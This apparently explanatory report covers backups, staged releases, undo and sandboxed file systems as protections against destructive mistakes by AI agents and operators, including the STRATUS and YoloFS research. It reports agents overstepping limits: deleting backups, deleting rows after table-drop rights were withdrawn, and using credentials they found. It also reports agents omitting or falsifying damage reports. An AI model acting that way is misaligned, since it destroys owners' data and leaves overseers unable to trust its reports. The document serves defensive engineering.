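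In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, disputed this. Its investigation blamed "the human factor" at the production company, Mastiff, and "not AI" (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) also reports that the investigation found no AI involvement. The case is still useful here because of what happened to the backup.

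TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the main problem was that the backup hadn't worked. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff could edit the season again, but the premiere moved from 22 November into 2027. Re-editing was the slow fallback. The faster one, restoring the finished edit from backup, had been unavailable since the backup stopped working, which was before anyone deleted anything. A trial restore in September might have revealed the fault while the edit was still on the server.

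### Backups under separate credentials

An agent may delete a backup without touching the original. Kaya and colleagues gave small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, access to the databases of a simulated shop. Each database contained a full copy of the orders table beside the original. With each database system's default access, the agents caused permanent losses in 392 trials. In 215 of those, the only protected records they destroyed were in the backup copy. In most of these 215 trials, the agent had been asked to remove everything the application did not use, and the list of tables to keep omitted the backup. In 61, the agent had been asked to free disk space and dropped the backup to do so.

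An application keeps running after such a deletion, so the loss may go unnoticed until the next restore. Stricter permissions reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the researchers withdrew the right to drop or empty whole tables, some agents deleted the rows with a command they were still allowed to use. This happened in 14 of 72 paired trials of the disk-space task on PostgreSQL and MySQL. An operator can avoid depending on command-level permissions by keeping a copy that the agent's credentials cannot reach.

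The copy also needs a separate failure domain, so that no single event can destroy both it and the original. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) recommends a separate account, a separate region or snapshots that nobody can alter. A separate region alone protects against a fire in one data centre, but not against a command that applies to the whole account. In 2024 Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the infrastructure of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that copies in another region did not prevent the loss, but a backup with a different company saved the data.

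PocketOS benefited from a separate copy because the agent could not reach Railway's offsite backups. Kaya and colleagues describe a similar recovery at DataTalks.Club in February 2026, where an agent deleted a production database along with its automatic snapshots. Amazon, the host, recovered the data a day later from a snapshot that its support staff held internally. Both owners had to wait for their host to find a copy they did not control. A company that wants to know its recovery time in advance needs an independent copy that it can restore itself.

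### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the system marks data for removal and removes it later. In Railway's version, which Abdelwahab had described before the incident, the software calculates when the deletion is due and marks the volume, and a user can cancel until then. This works only if somebody notices the mistake and cancels in time, and if every route to deletion observes the delay, which Railway's API did not.

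Two database systems tested by Kaya and colleagues show the effect of such defaults. Apache Cassandra takes a snapshot before anyone drops or empties a table. With default access, agents destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 trials on Cassandra, and its snapshots reversed all of those losses. On ClickHouse, agents destroyed protected records in 68 trials, and 17 losses remained after the recovery procedure, partly because ClickHouse can restore a dropped table but not deleted rows. The researchers ran these recoveries within seconds. ClickHouse normally allows eight minutes to restore a dropped table. Crane's alert went out within ten minutes of the deletion, so an eight-minute window might already have closed.

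Even a two-day delay before deletion is too short for damage that stays hidden, such as wrong prices found at the end of the month. Delayed deletion also doesn't protect against an agent that overwrites good records with bad ones, because nothing is deleted. Older independent backups cover both cases, but restoring one loses the work done since it was made.

### Restore drills

Staff run a restore drill to practice recovering a system from its backups and checking the result. Kaya and colleagues automated one with a script that applied a fixed list of typical mistakes to four database systems, with no model involved. Without any preparation, 15 to 18 of the mistakes caused permanent loss on each system. After the researchers set up the minimum backup that each vendor documents, none of the mistakes caused permanent loss. They had taken each backup just before the mistake, with no new orders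 in between, so the result shows that the procedures work but not how much data a real company would lose.

The drill also revealed a problem that counting rows would have missed. One of the scripted mistakes created a new administrator account. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the application's databases brought back the data but did not remove that account. If an agent had created it, the company would have recovered its orders while an unauthorized account kept full control. A useful drill therefore checks permissions as well as data.

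A restore drill should also reproduce the loss that the backup is meant to cover. If PocketOS had practised by restoring a backup into the existing volume, the drill could have succeeded every month without revealing that the backups would disappear with the volume. A better drill would start with an empty account and no access to the original disk. Staff could then see how old the newest usable copy was and time the recovery.

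Replit now makes users type "restore" before a restore replaces newer data. It keeps the replaced data, but users need help from its support staff to get that data back.

### What agents add to old mistakes

One reply is that careless operators have always lost data in these ways. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, the Railway user sungkhum asked what the company would change after PocketOS, and another user answered that anyone who didn't leave a production key in a random file "should be fine". No agent was involved when UniSuper lost its infrastructure or, by TV4's account, when Mastiff lost its edit. Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 72 agent incidents that caused real-world harm and found no attacker in 62 of them. In those 62, the agents had mostly missed an ordinary hazard while doing what their task required.

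The reply is largely right about the remedies, since separate backups, delayed deletion and drills would also protect a company from a tired engineer. But agents make the old mistakes more likely to do damage, starting with how they treat credentials. Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the PocketOS loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production, but in Crane's account nobody made that decision, because the agent searched for a token and found one. The risk from a forgotten key in an unrelated file is small when only a few colleagues might come across it, but grows when a program can search every file it can read as soon as a login fails.

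Anthropic had seen similar behaviour before the incident. According to The American Bazaar, Claude Opus 4.6 had, in testing, used a GitHub access token belonging to another user and a Slack token it found in its environment. How often agents do this varies widely. When Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a table, agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly because they rarely came across it. But Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password. An operator should therefore count every credential an agent can read as part of its permissions.

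An agent's speed reduces the chance that somebody will intervene. A person can also send a delete request in seconds, but would probably take longer to find the token and work out the command, and might ask a colleague before sending it. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. If its first error damages the data, trying to repair it may destroy the backup.

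Agents can also fail to report damage or report it falsely. In at least 20% of the trials in which they caused damage, the agents that Kaya and colleagues tested left no usable report, mostly because they ran out of turns first. At least 4% of the reports they did write missed or denied the change. These were small models, and larger ones may report more reliably, but Replit's commercial agent made a false statement about the fallback itself. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. The quickest way to do that is to open the list of backups and try restoring one to a separate copy.

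## The Google Cloud outage of June 2025 and changes released in stages

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud and Google Workspace began rejecting customers' requests around the world. The outage hit dozens of products, including Gmail and cloud storage, and Google (2025) said it lasted three hours. Unlike PocketOS, Google still had its fallback, an off switch that its engineers could use to disable the code that failed. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report, which explains how a cautious release still failed everywhere at once and why one large region recovered later than the others.

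### Staged code and unstaged data

The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorized and within the customer's quota, or limit on use. Each region, a group of data centres, runs its own copy with its own database of policies. On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check and released it region by region, so that a fault would appear in one region before the code reached the next. But the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release, so the new version reached every region without the fault appearing.

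At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update added a quota policy with blank fields. Google copied it to every region within seconds, as it does with quota policies, because quotas apply worldwide. Service Control could not handle the blank fields, so it crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

A staged release tests only the conditions that occur during it. Suppose faulty code runs on a fraction q of requests. The chance that n independent requests all miss it is (1 − q)^n. If q is 1 in 10,000, a trial of 10,000 requests has a 37% chance of missing the fault, and a trial of 50,000 has a less than 1% chance. In Google's release q was zero, so no number of requests would have revealed the fault. To run the code, the engineers would have had to add a policy that triggered it, and the copying system would have sent that policy to every region too. Google has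 since promised to spread such data in stages, with enough time to detect errors.

### How the restart overloaded a database

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its large online services running, began investigating within two minutes of the outage's start and found the cause within ten. Their off switch, which the report calls a "red-button", disabled the new check. It was ready about 25 minutes after the outage began, and they had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes. A rehearsal might have shortened the quarter of an hour between finding the cause and having the switch ready, but the report doesn't mention one.

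Smaller regions recovered first, while full recovery in us-central1, one of the larger regions, took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes. The crashed copies of Service Control there restarted together and overloaded the database that held their policies. They lacked randomized exponential backoff, which makes a program wait a random time before retrying and widens the range of possible waits after each failure. Engineers had to limit how many copies could start at once and send some traffic to other databases.

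A simultaneous restart can get stuck. Suppose 6,000 copies each need one read, and the database answers 200 reads a second in the order they arrive. It could serve all the copies in 30 seconds if they waited, but if each one gives up after five seconds and asks again, only the first 1,000 get an answer in time. The database then processes abandoned requests while new ones arrive faster than it can clear them. Starting 150 copies a second would avoid the queue and bring back all 6,000 in 40 seconds.

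Recovery time therefore depends on how much has to recover at once. A company may restore one database in 40 minutes during a drill, but the same restore could take hours when every customer of its cloud provider needs one. Google's first public notice of the outage appeared about an hour late because its status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed. Some customers' own monitoring failed along with that infrastructure.

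Google Cloud (2026) describes a similar shortage in a British region on 20 October 2026. A power failure shut down one zone, and customers' systems automatically began switching to the neighbouring zones. The sudden demand used up the spare capacity there, and some systems failed to switch. Emergency generators should have prevented the shutdown, but they did not start. A routine load test on 14 October had revealed problems, and staff had disconnected one of the two power feeds for repairs. The generators' controller still measured voltage on the disconnected feed, so it sent no start signal when the other feed failed. A test meant to keep the fallback reliable had thus led to repairs during which the fallback did not work.

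### Canary releases and automatic rollback

A canary release gives a new version to a small share of users first, so that a fault does limited harm before anyone notices it. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Send a small share of traffic, such as 5%, to the new version (the canary), and leave the rest on the old version (the control group).
2. Measure the same things for both groups over the same period.
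3. If the canary does clearly worse, send its traffic back to the old version.
4. If the two groups do about equally well, increase the canary's share and measure again.

In Google's example, the new version fails 20% of requests. Releasing it to everyone would cause 20% of all requests to fail, while a canary release that receives 5% of traffic would cause 1% to fail (0.05 × 0.20). An overall error rate of 1% can look like ordinary noise, so the monitoring has to count errors separately for each version. The two versions should also run at the same time, because comparing Monday's new version with Sunday's old one partly measures the difference between a working day and a weekend.

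Software can carry out step 3 automatically if engineers choose a threshold. Spinnaker is a release tool built by Netflix and Google. Its *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a score of 95 for a pass and 75 for a marginal result, then adjusting both to the application. If the limits are too strict, good releases fail and operators may ignore the canary or turn it off, just as pilots might have turned off Auto GCAS. Errors from before the canary began can also trigger a rollback if the metric is errors per hour and the canary lasts only 30 minutes.

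A rollback also requires enough servers on the old version to take the traffic back. This is easy when the canary has 5% of the traffic, but harder once most servers have moved to the new version. Some teams keep a complete second set of servers, an arrangement called blue/green deployment, which takes twice the hardware but lets them go back by changing a router setting.

A canary lets some harm happen and measures it, unlike a safety filter. That is reasonable when the harm is a slow web page, but not when it is the deletion of customers' records, because 5% of customers is already too many. An agent can use a similar rule for its own repairs if they are reversible, as STRATUS does when it commits or aborts according to a severity score.

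*Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. Even if this estimate is right, the remaining three quarters need some other protection.

### Feature flags

A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release. Engineers install the code everywhere with the flag off, then turn it on for internal projects, and then for customers region by region. Google had an off switch for its new check, but the check was active everywhere until somebody disabled it.

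According to Google's report, a flag would have caught the fault in staging. This is true only if a policy that triggered the faulty code had arrived while the flag was on in just a few places. If the engineers had turned the flag on everywhere by 11 June and the first such policy had arrived on the 12th, the outage would have been the same. To catch the fault earlier, they would have needed to send a test policy through the code at each stage. Google's promise to spread data gradually is therefore at least as important as its promise to use flags.

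Changing a setting can be as risky as releasing code. In February 2026 a configuration change activated a faulty code path in the safety-filtering service for Google's Gemini models. Customers saw errors for almost two hours, according to Google Cloud's report. An automatic alert reached engineers after 17 minutes, and they rolled back the change. They also added capacity to stabilize the service, because the fault had reduced how much it could handle.

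### Commit confirmed

A wrong setting on a network router can cut off the connection that an engineer needs to correct it. Juniper's *Commit the Configuration* describes a command for this problem, "commit confirmed". The router checks the new configuration for syntax errors, saves the old one, activates the new one and starts a timer, which runs for ten minutes by default. Unless the engineer confirms the change before the timer runs out, the router automatically returns to the old configuration, which restores access if the change had locked the engineer out.

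The fallback runs on the router, so it needs no network connection or login. Railway's deletion delay has the opposite default, because the deletion goes ahead if nobody acts. Undoing the change by default suits agents, which may lose their connection or run out of turns partway through a task.

The timer offers no protection if the agent confirms its own change immediately. A harness could withhold the confirmation until a test over a fresh connection succeeds. It should also give the agent a private editing session, because in the router's shared mode one user's commit activates everyone's pending edits, including unfinished ones. If a wrong firewall rule exposes a database for ten minutes, the command can restore the old settings, but someone may already have copied the data.

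### Changing a database column by expand and contract

Barnett, in *Backward compatible database changes*, points out that a program and its database cannot change at exactly the same moment. For a while, old and new versions of the program may have to use the same table. The expand and contract method allows for this by adding the table's new structure first and removing the old structure last. Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) applies the method to a table of users, splitting the Name column into FirstName and LastName.

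| Step | Does rollback still work? | What rollback would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the two new columns, empty | Yes, by removing them | Nothing |
| 2. Write each change to the old and new columns | Yes, by reinstalling the old program | Nothing, though the new columns stop receiving updates |
| 3. Copy existing names into the new columns | Yes | Only the copying work |
| 4. Read from the new columns | Yes, by reading Name again | Nothing, because Name is still up to date |
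| 5. Stop writing to Name | Only after copying newer names back into it | Without that copy, all names added or changed since this step |
| 6. Delete Name | Only from a backup, or by joining the new columns | Changes since the backup, or any title or suffix that the copying dropped |

Through step 4, the team can use reinstalling the old program as its backup policy without losing any names. After step 5, reinstalling alone would bring back outdated names, so the backup policy must include copying the newer names into the old column first.

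The table assumes that step 2 writes to both the old and new columns correctly. Microsoft's sample code for this step, taken literally, rebuilds Name from the stored first and last names before it assigns the new ones. Name then contains the user's previous name, or just a space if the new columns were still empty. Users may notice while the program reads from Name. After step 4 the mistake is hidden, and a rollback would bring the wrong names back. Counting the rows where the old and new columns disagree would reveal the mistake in advance.

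A rollback can also leave outdated data that the next attempt doesn't correct. Suppose the team goes back from step 2, and a user then changes her name through the old program, which updates only Name. Microsoft's copying script fills only rows where a new column is empty, so on the next attempt it skips her row and leaves her old name in the new columns. The team can avoid this by emptying those columns before trying again.

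A reader of Microsoft's article pointed out that adding new users can fail in step 5 if the database requires a value in Name, because the program no longer provides one.

Programs the team has forgotten may still read the old column. Barnett suggests renaming it before deleting it, so that a forgotten program produces an error but nobody loses data. Microsoft advises against a similar method, withdrawing permission to read the column, because it can cause an outage, and recommends checking records of recent queries first. A team can check those records and then rename the column, since a rename is quick to reverse.

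### Branches and proposed changes for coding agents

For source code, a branch keeps changes separate until somebody merges them into the main version. A diff lists the lines a change would add or remove, so a reviewer can read the change before accepting it. OpenAI (2025) released its coding agent Codex with this arrangement. Each agent could edit files and run tests in its own container, an isolated environment with a copy of the user's code and no internet access while the agent worked. The user could then inspect the result and turn it into a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a diff. If the user rejected the proposal, the main version stayed unchanged.

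Merging can be the first of several staged commits. Once code has passed tests and review and been merged, it can go to a canary, and a feature flag can keep new functions off until the canary succeeds. But the branch protects only the files it contains, so it would not have saved the production records in the offline copy of the Replit incident.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. Git, the most common system for managing branches, protects against only part of this risk. It doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has set it to ignore, and an agent can delete the folder where Git stores its history.

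The researchers built YoloFS, a file system that stages every file change an agent makes. When a command edits or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original untouched, but the agent sees the changed version. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the changed files for the agent, which can return to an earlier snapshot. The agent cannot commit its changes. At the end, the user reviews them and commits or discards them.

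Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting script that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it saw the changes but accepted them as normal, including one in which a deployment script had deleted the source folder. The original files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes, but the experiment did not test whether users would. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file unusually easy to spot.

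Staging also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user's permission an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. It succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a file system for agents that try several solutions in parallel. Each attempt works in its own branch, and the first to succeed can commit its changes, which invalidates the others. Creating a branch takes less than 350 microseconds regardless of the project's size, and committing a small change takes less than a millisecond. But when Zhong and colleagues read a large staged file already in memory, BranchFS was 62% to 93% slower than the ordinary file system, while YoloFS was about as fast as the ordinary one.

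BranchFS also differs in that its software library can commit automatically when an attempt succeeds. If success means passing the tests, a fault that the tests miss goes straight into the shared files. *Aegis OS* (2026) likewise gives each agent a separate copy of the files, but merges the agents' work afterwards. Two changes that pass their tests separately can fail together, so the tests should run again after the merge. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) works at a smaller scale, taking a snapshot before each tool call.

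These systems stage files, so outgoing messages and payments need a separate holding queue.

### Damage that appears after the canary

Some damage appears too slowly for a canary to catch. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes canaries as checks for obvious harm that usually run for a few hours to a day. Suppose a new version leaks 200 MB of memory an hour on servers with 8 GB to spare. The servers run out of memory after 40 hours, but a four-hour canary ends with 800 MB gone and no errors.

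A longer canary at a busy time of day would catch more of these faults. Google's canary chapter recommends several stages, starting with a small group and obvious signals such as crashes, then moving to larger groups that allow slower or noisier measurements. It also advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes, such as encoding a whole video. But a team that releases every day cannot run each canary for a week.

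Rolling back a program leaves the records it has already written unchanged. Suppose a shop takes 20,000 orders a day and a new version stores the wrong tax on each one. A one-day canary with 5% of the traffic puts the wrong tax on 1,000 orders. If the canary passes and the accountants find the mistake after 29 days of full release, 581,000 orders are wrong. The shop can correct them only if it knows which version wrote each one and still has the information needed to recalculate the tax.

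Evidence is limited on how often damage caused by agents stays hidden. Zhong and colleagues could tell from some reports when the user noticed harm to files. In those reports, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, because people cannot report damage they have not found.

A team should therefore not use the length of a canary to decide how long to keep the ability to roll back. In the column example, a quarterly report that still reads Name will not fail after step 5, but it will show outdated names, and people may not notice until the report comes out. Keeping the old column takes few resources. An agent could carry out all six steps in a few minutes, removing the column before anyone could find the problem. The harness can prevent this by withholding permission to delete the column until somebody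 has checked the next quarterly report.

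## STRATUS, an operations agent that undoes failed repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that repairs failing cloud services without waiting for an engineer. Unlike a canary release, STRATUS starts from a service that has already failed, so its fallback is the state in which it found the service. If a repair makes the failure worse, STRATUS undoes the repair and tries a different one.

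### Four agents in a fixed order

STRATUS works on Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes starts and stops programs in small units called pods. An operator describes the state they want, such as three pods of a certain program, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the cluster until it matches.

The detection agent reads logs and other measurements to check whether something has failed. The diagnosis agent looks for the faulty part and the cause. The mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and the undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. A state machine, ordinary code with fixed stages and fixed rules for moving between them, controls which agent runs next, so no language model can skip the undo.

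The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. The mitigation agent may change the cluster, but software checks each command first and blocks any that delete a namespace (a group of related resources), open an interactive session or join several commands on one line. Where Kubernetes supports it, STRATUS also does a dry run, which shows what a command would do without doing it. Without the checks, 10.5% of the commands STRATUS issued with OpenAI's GPT-4o would have hung.

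STRATUS checks whether a repair has worked by seeing if the original alert has cleared, test requests succeed and the pods are running normally. In one test problem, a service had started with the wrong program file. All its pods looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS therefore kept working, found the wrong file and replaced it, after which all 120 test requests succeeded.

### Transactional no-regression

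Chen and colleagues call their safety property transactional no-regression. It limits how bad the service may be between repair attempts, as measured by a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × service-level violations + w₃ × lost capacity

The severity score of a state s is a weighted sum of the numbers of active alerts, broken promises to customers (such as a maximum response time) and unhealthy machines, with positive weights. A complete outage has infinite severity. Chen and colleagues do not specify the weights. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, for example, four alerts, one broken promise and two unhealthy machines give 4 + 2 + 6 = 12.

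The property rests on three assumptions. Only one agent at a time can change the system. Undo is faithful, meaning that it restores the recorded state exactly. Each attempted repair, called a transaction, contains at most 20 commands. A transaction then runs as follows:

1. Record the current state, s_pre.
2. Run the repair's commands in order, which leads to a new state, s_post.
3. If the system has not crashed and μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre), commit the repair, which means keeping it.
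4. Otherwise, abort the repair and restore s_pre.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves all work off a machine by closing it to new pods, evicting the existing ones and starting more copies elsewhere. Severity begins at 12, rises to 18 during the move and ends at 9. STRATUS commits the repair because 9 is less than 12. In another example, the agent stops a service, gives it a faulty program version and starts three copies. Severity goes from 15 to 24 to 30, so STRATUS aborts the repair and severity returns to 15. Checking severity after every command would have stopped the bad repair sooner, but it would also have stopped the good one at 18.

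The proof is by induction on the states between transactions. Let b be the severity when the detection agent finds the failure, so the first state has severity b. Suppose a state s has severity at most b. If an agent only reads, the state does not change. If a repair commits, the new severity is at most that of s. If a repair aborts, undo restores s. In each case the next state has severity at most b, so every state does. The same steps show that severity never rises from one of these states to the next.

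Like the proof for safety filters, this proof does not depend on the quality of the agent's plans, but unlike a safety filter, STRATUS acts first and then measures the result. The property doesn't guarantee a successful repair, because an agent whose attempts all aborted would also satisfy it.

### The undo stack

Every command that changes something must be reversible. STRATUS rejects destructive commands that can't be undone, or its tools replace them with reversible ones. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, the tool moves the file to a backup volume, and undo can move it back. A similar replacement would have saved PocketOS's data if the agent could not also empty the backup volume. The moved files take up space, so somebody eventually has to delete them permanently.

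STRATUS keeps a stack, a list in which the newest entry comes off first. Each entry contains a command, the kind of object it changed and a saved state of that object. Suppose the agent deletes a pod and then edits a service's settings twice. The undo agent first restores the settings from before the second edit, then those from before the first, and finally the pod. If it restored the settings in the opposite order, the first edit would remain. The undo agent follows the list without using a model to decide what to do.

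This method suits Kubernetes because undoing a change mostly means resubmitting the old description and letting Kubernetes restore the cluster to match it. The description covers things like which version of a program runs and in how many copies, but not the rows that a faulty version wrote to a database. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an application's own data and its dealings with outside systems may need compensating actions instead, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

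### Where the guarantee can fail

The last case of the proof fails without faithful undo. Suppose each undo leaves one new alert with a weight of 1. STRATUS allows nine retries, so if the first attempt and all the retries fail, severity rises from 15 to 25. The commit rule would not detect this increase, because it compares the state after each repair only with the state before that repair. The harness could measure severity again after every undo and call an engineer if it exceeds the original value.

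A complete outage is harder to undo. The rule requires STRATUS to restore the earlier state even after a crash, but its undo agent works by sending commands to Kubernetes. If a repair disabled the part of Kubernetes that accepts commands, the undo agent could not run. The "commit confirmed" command avoids this problem by keeping its fallback on the router.

STRATUS's single-writer assumption covers only its own agents. If traffic doubles during a repair, an autoscaler, a program that adjusts capacity to demand, might raise a service from three copies to six. If the agent had also edited that service, undo could set it back to three.

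A service can also get worse without anyone changing it. For example, a second machine may fail while the diagnosis agent is reading logs, raising severity above b, even though the proof assumes that a read leaves the state unchanged. The score combines such changes with the agent's own effects. If a repair lowers severity from 15 to 11 while an unrelated fault adds 5, the total is 16 and STRATUS undoes a good repair. If a brief fault instead raises the starting score from 15 to 20 and then clears by itself, a harmful repair that raises the underlying severity from 15 to 18 would commit because 18 is below 20.

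The severity score misses some damage. Deleting a backup triggers no alert and violates no commitment to customers, so severity stays the same and STRATUS commits the repair. Only the checks on individual commands could prevent the deletion. A repair that causes a slow memory leak would also be committed, because STRATUS measures severity as soon as the last command finishes.

Even when the guarantee holds, customers experience everything that happens inside a transaction. Chen and colleagues call the severities inside a transaction hidden because the other agents do not see them. In the faulty-version example, customers would have been better off during the attempt if STRATUS had done nothing. The limit of 20 commands restricts this harm only loosely, since one command can stop every copy of a service. The researchers chose 20 after testing how the number of steps affected success. With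 GPT-4o, the success rate rose from zero at three steps to about 54% at ten and levelled off after 15. The experiment did not measure the harm that longer attempts can do.

An operator could set a ceiling on severity inside a transaction. A ceiling of 20 would allow the move that peaked at 18 and stop the faulty version at 24, before it reached 30. But it would also block another of the paper's examples, an upgrade whose severity passes through 22 on its way from 15 to 11.

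### Rewind, repair and replay

The idea of undo for a whole service predates language-model agents. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) designed such an undo for human operators, because studies had attributed roughly 20% to 50% of outages to operators' mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite their work as the model for STRATUS's undo.

Brown and Patterson built an email server that recovers in three steps. Rewind returns the entire server, including its operating system and mailboxes, to an earlier snapshot. Repair lets the operator change anything that might have caused the problem. Replay then repeats the requests that users and other mail servers made since the snapshot, so that the repaired server can handle them correctly.

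Suppose an operator misconfigures a spam filter and it deletes good mail for three hours. Restoring a backup from before the mistake would remove the bad filter but lose three hours of mail. With replay, the same messages arrive again and pass through the corrected filter.

To make this possible, a program in front of the mail server records each request before the server handles it. The record contains what the user wanted, such as deleting a particular message, and does not depend on what a faulty server then did. If the software instead copied the later data back onto the server, it would overwrite the repair.

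Replay can contradict what people have already seen, as when the corrected filter removes a message that a user may have read. If the new results differ from the original ones, the software puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. When the server cannot deliver a message, it waits four hours before sending the final failure notice. If wrong settings caused the failure, the operator can correct them in that time and deliver the message.

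Brown and Patterson tested the system with 10,000 simulated users and half an hour of busy traffic. Rewinding took just under ten minutes. The storage system's built-in restore took eight seconds, but the operator could not have reversed it. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so half an hour of requests took about 23 minutes. Recovery time therefore grows with the delay before somebody notices the mistake.

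They restored the whole server because undoing individual changes requires knowing exactly what the software changed, and might miss damaged data. STRATUS undoes individual changes, which is quicker and leaves customers' newer data alone, but it can only reverse changes recorded on the stack. STRATUS also has no replay, so requests that fail during a bad repair stay failed unless the customer tries again. Recording and replaying them would reduce the harm for services such as email, where a delay of a few minutes is acceptable, but would help less for an online shop, where a customer who sees an error may buy elsewhere.

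### How much undo helped

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks that inject faults into small cloud applications and check whether an agent can repair the service. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems, compared with 6 for the benchmark's own agent. On ITBench it solved 9 of 18, or 50%, compared with 9.2% for that benchmark's agent. STRATUS was slower, averaging 13.5 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, while the benchmark's agent took less than four.

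These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models have long surpassed it. The comparison between versions of STRATUS is more useful, because each version used the same model.

| Version of STRATUS with GPT-4o | AIOpsLab problems solved | ITBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| No retry | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 2 of 18 (11.1%) |
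| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |

Retrying helped little on AIOpsLab unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt. The researchers explain that failed repairs leave the system in a worse state, which makes the next repair harder. The version without undo also took longer, about 20 minutes per problem.

With 13 problems, each one changes the success rate by 7.7 percentage points, so chance could account for part of the difference. A second experiment gives some idea of how much the results vary. When Chen and colleagues raised the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, the full version's success rate fell to between 33% and 56%. The largest drop was equivalent to just under five problems, while the version without undo solved six fewer. Undo probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

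The AIOpsLab experiment also tests something slightly different from the formal rule. Under the rule, STRATUS keeps an unsuccessful repair if severity has not risen. But Chen and colleagues write that in the experiment, STRATUS returns to the original state before trying a new repair. The gain may therefore come from starting every attempt from the original state, and not specifically from blocking repairs that make things worse.

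On ITBench, undo made no difference to the number of problems solved. In eight of the problems, restarting the affected pods was enough, and a restart leaves little to undo. Restarting worked because the program that injected the fault did not recognize the new pods. Chen and colleagues warn that it might not work in real systems, where a wrong setting or a faulty disk would remain.

The STRATUS paper argues that undo still protects a system from side effects that trigger no alert. But the severity score would not detect most such effects either, so undo would remove them only if the repair failed for another reason.

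### Results with newer models

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested STRATUS again on 90 problems, including faults in hardware and operating systems. Several of the researchers had also worked on STRATUS. SREGym checks the live system and hides the program that injects faults, which makes superficial repairs less likely to pass.

With Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures, the highest rate of any agent tested. Clark and colleagues attribute this to undo and retry, but they did not test a version without undo. Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same model, repaired 75.6%, only slightly less than STRATUS, which was built specifically for such repairs.

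STRATUS lost this lead when the benchmark added noise, brief disturbances unrelated to the main fault. Its repair rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's was 76.3%. Clark and colleagues found that all the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they saw, even when it was noise. Noise might also cause STRATUS to keep or undo the wrong repairs, as in the example where an unrelated fault added 5 to the score. The experiment did not separate the effect of pursuing noise from the effect of these wrong decisions.

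There is some better evidence that an agent that often misdiagnoses failures at first benefits from being able to try again safely. With Sonnet 4.6 and no noise, STRATUS still repaired the service in 61.5% of the cases it had misdiagnosed, compared with 54.1% for Claude Code. STRATUS averaged 3.8 attempts in these cases and 1.9 when its diagnosis was right.

### Operations agents that limit or test repairs first

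Some newer systems rely more on safeguards applied before a repair. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a system that restricts agents to seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service, diverting its traffic or changing how many copies of it run. Each action comes with a rule for repeating, reversing or compensating for it. The system blocks irreversible actions unless a person authorizes them. Unlike STRATUS, it lets several repairs run at once if they affect different services.

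Bindschaedler counts a repair as harmful if it worsens response times or error rates by more than 10% for over 30 seconds. STRATUS's guarantee leaves out the harm that customers suffer during a repair, but this definition includes most of it. In tests on a small social network, agents with unrestricted tools caused harm in 27 of 30 incidents. Agents limited to the seven actions caused none in 30, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. In simulations with more pessimistic assumptions, the restricted agents caused harm in 24% of incidents, or 4% when another agent reviewed their plans.

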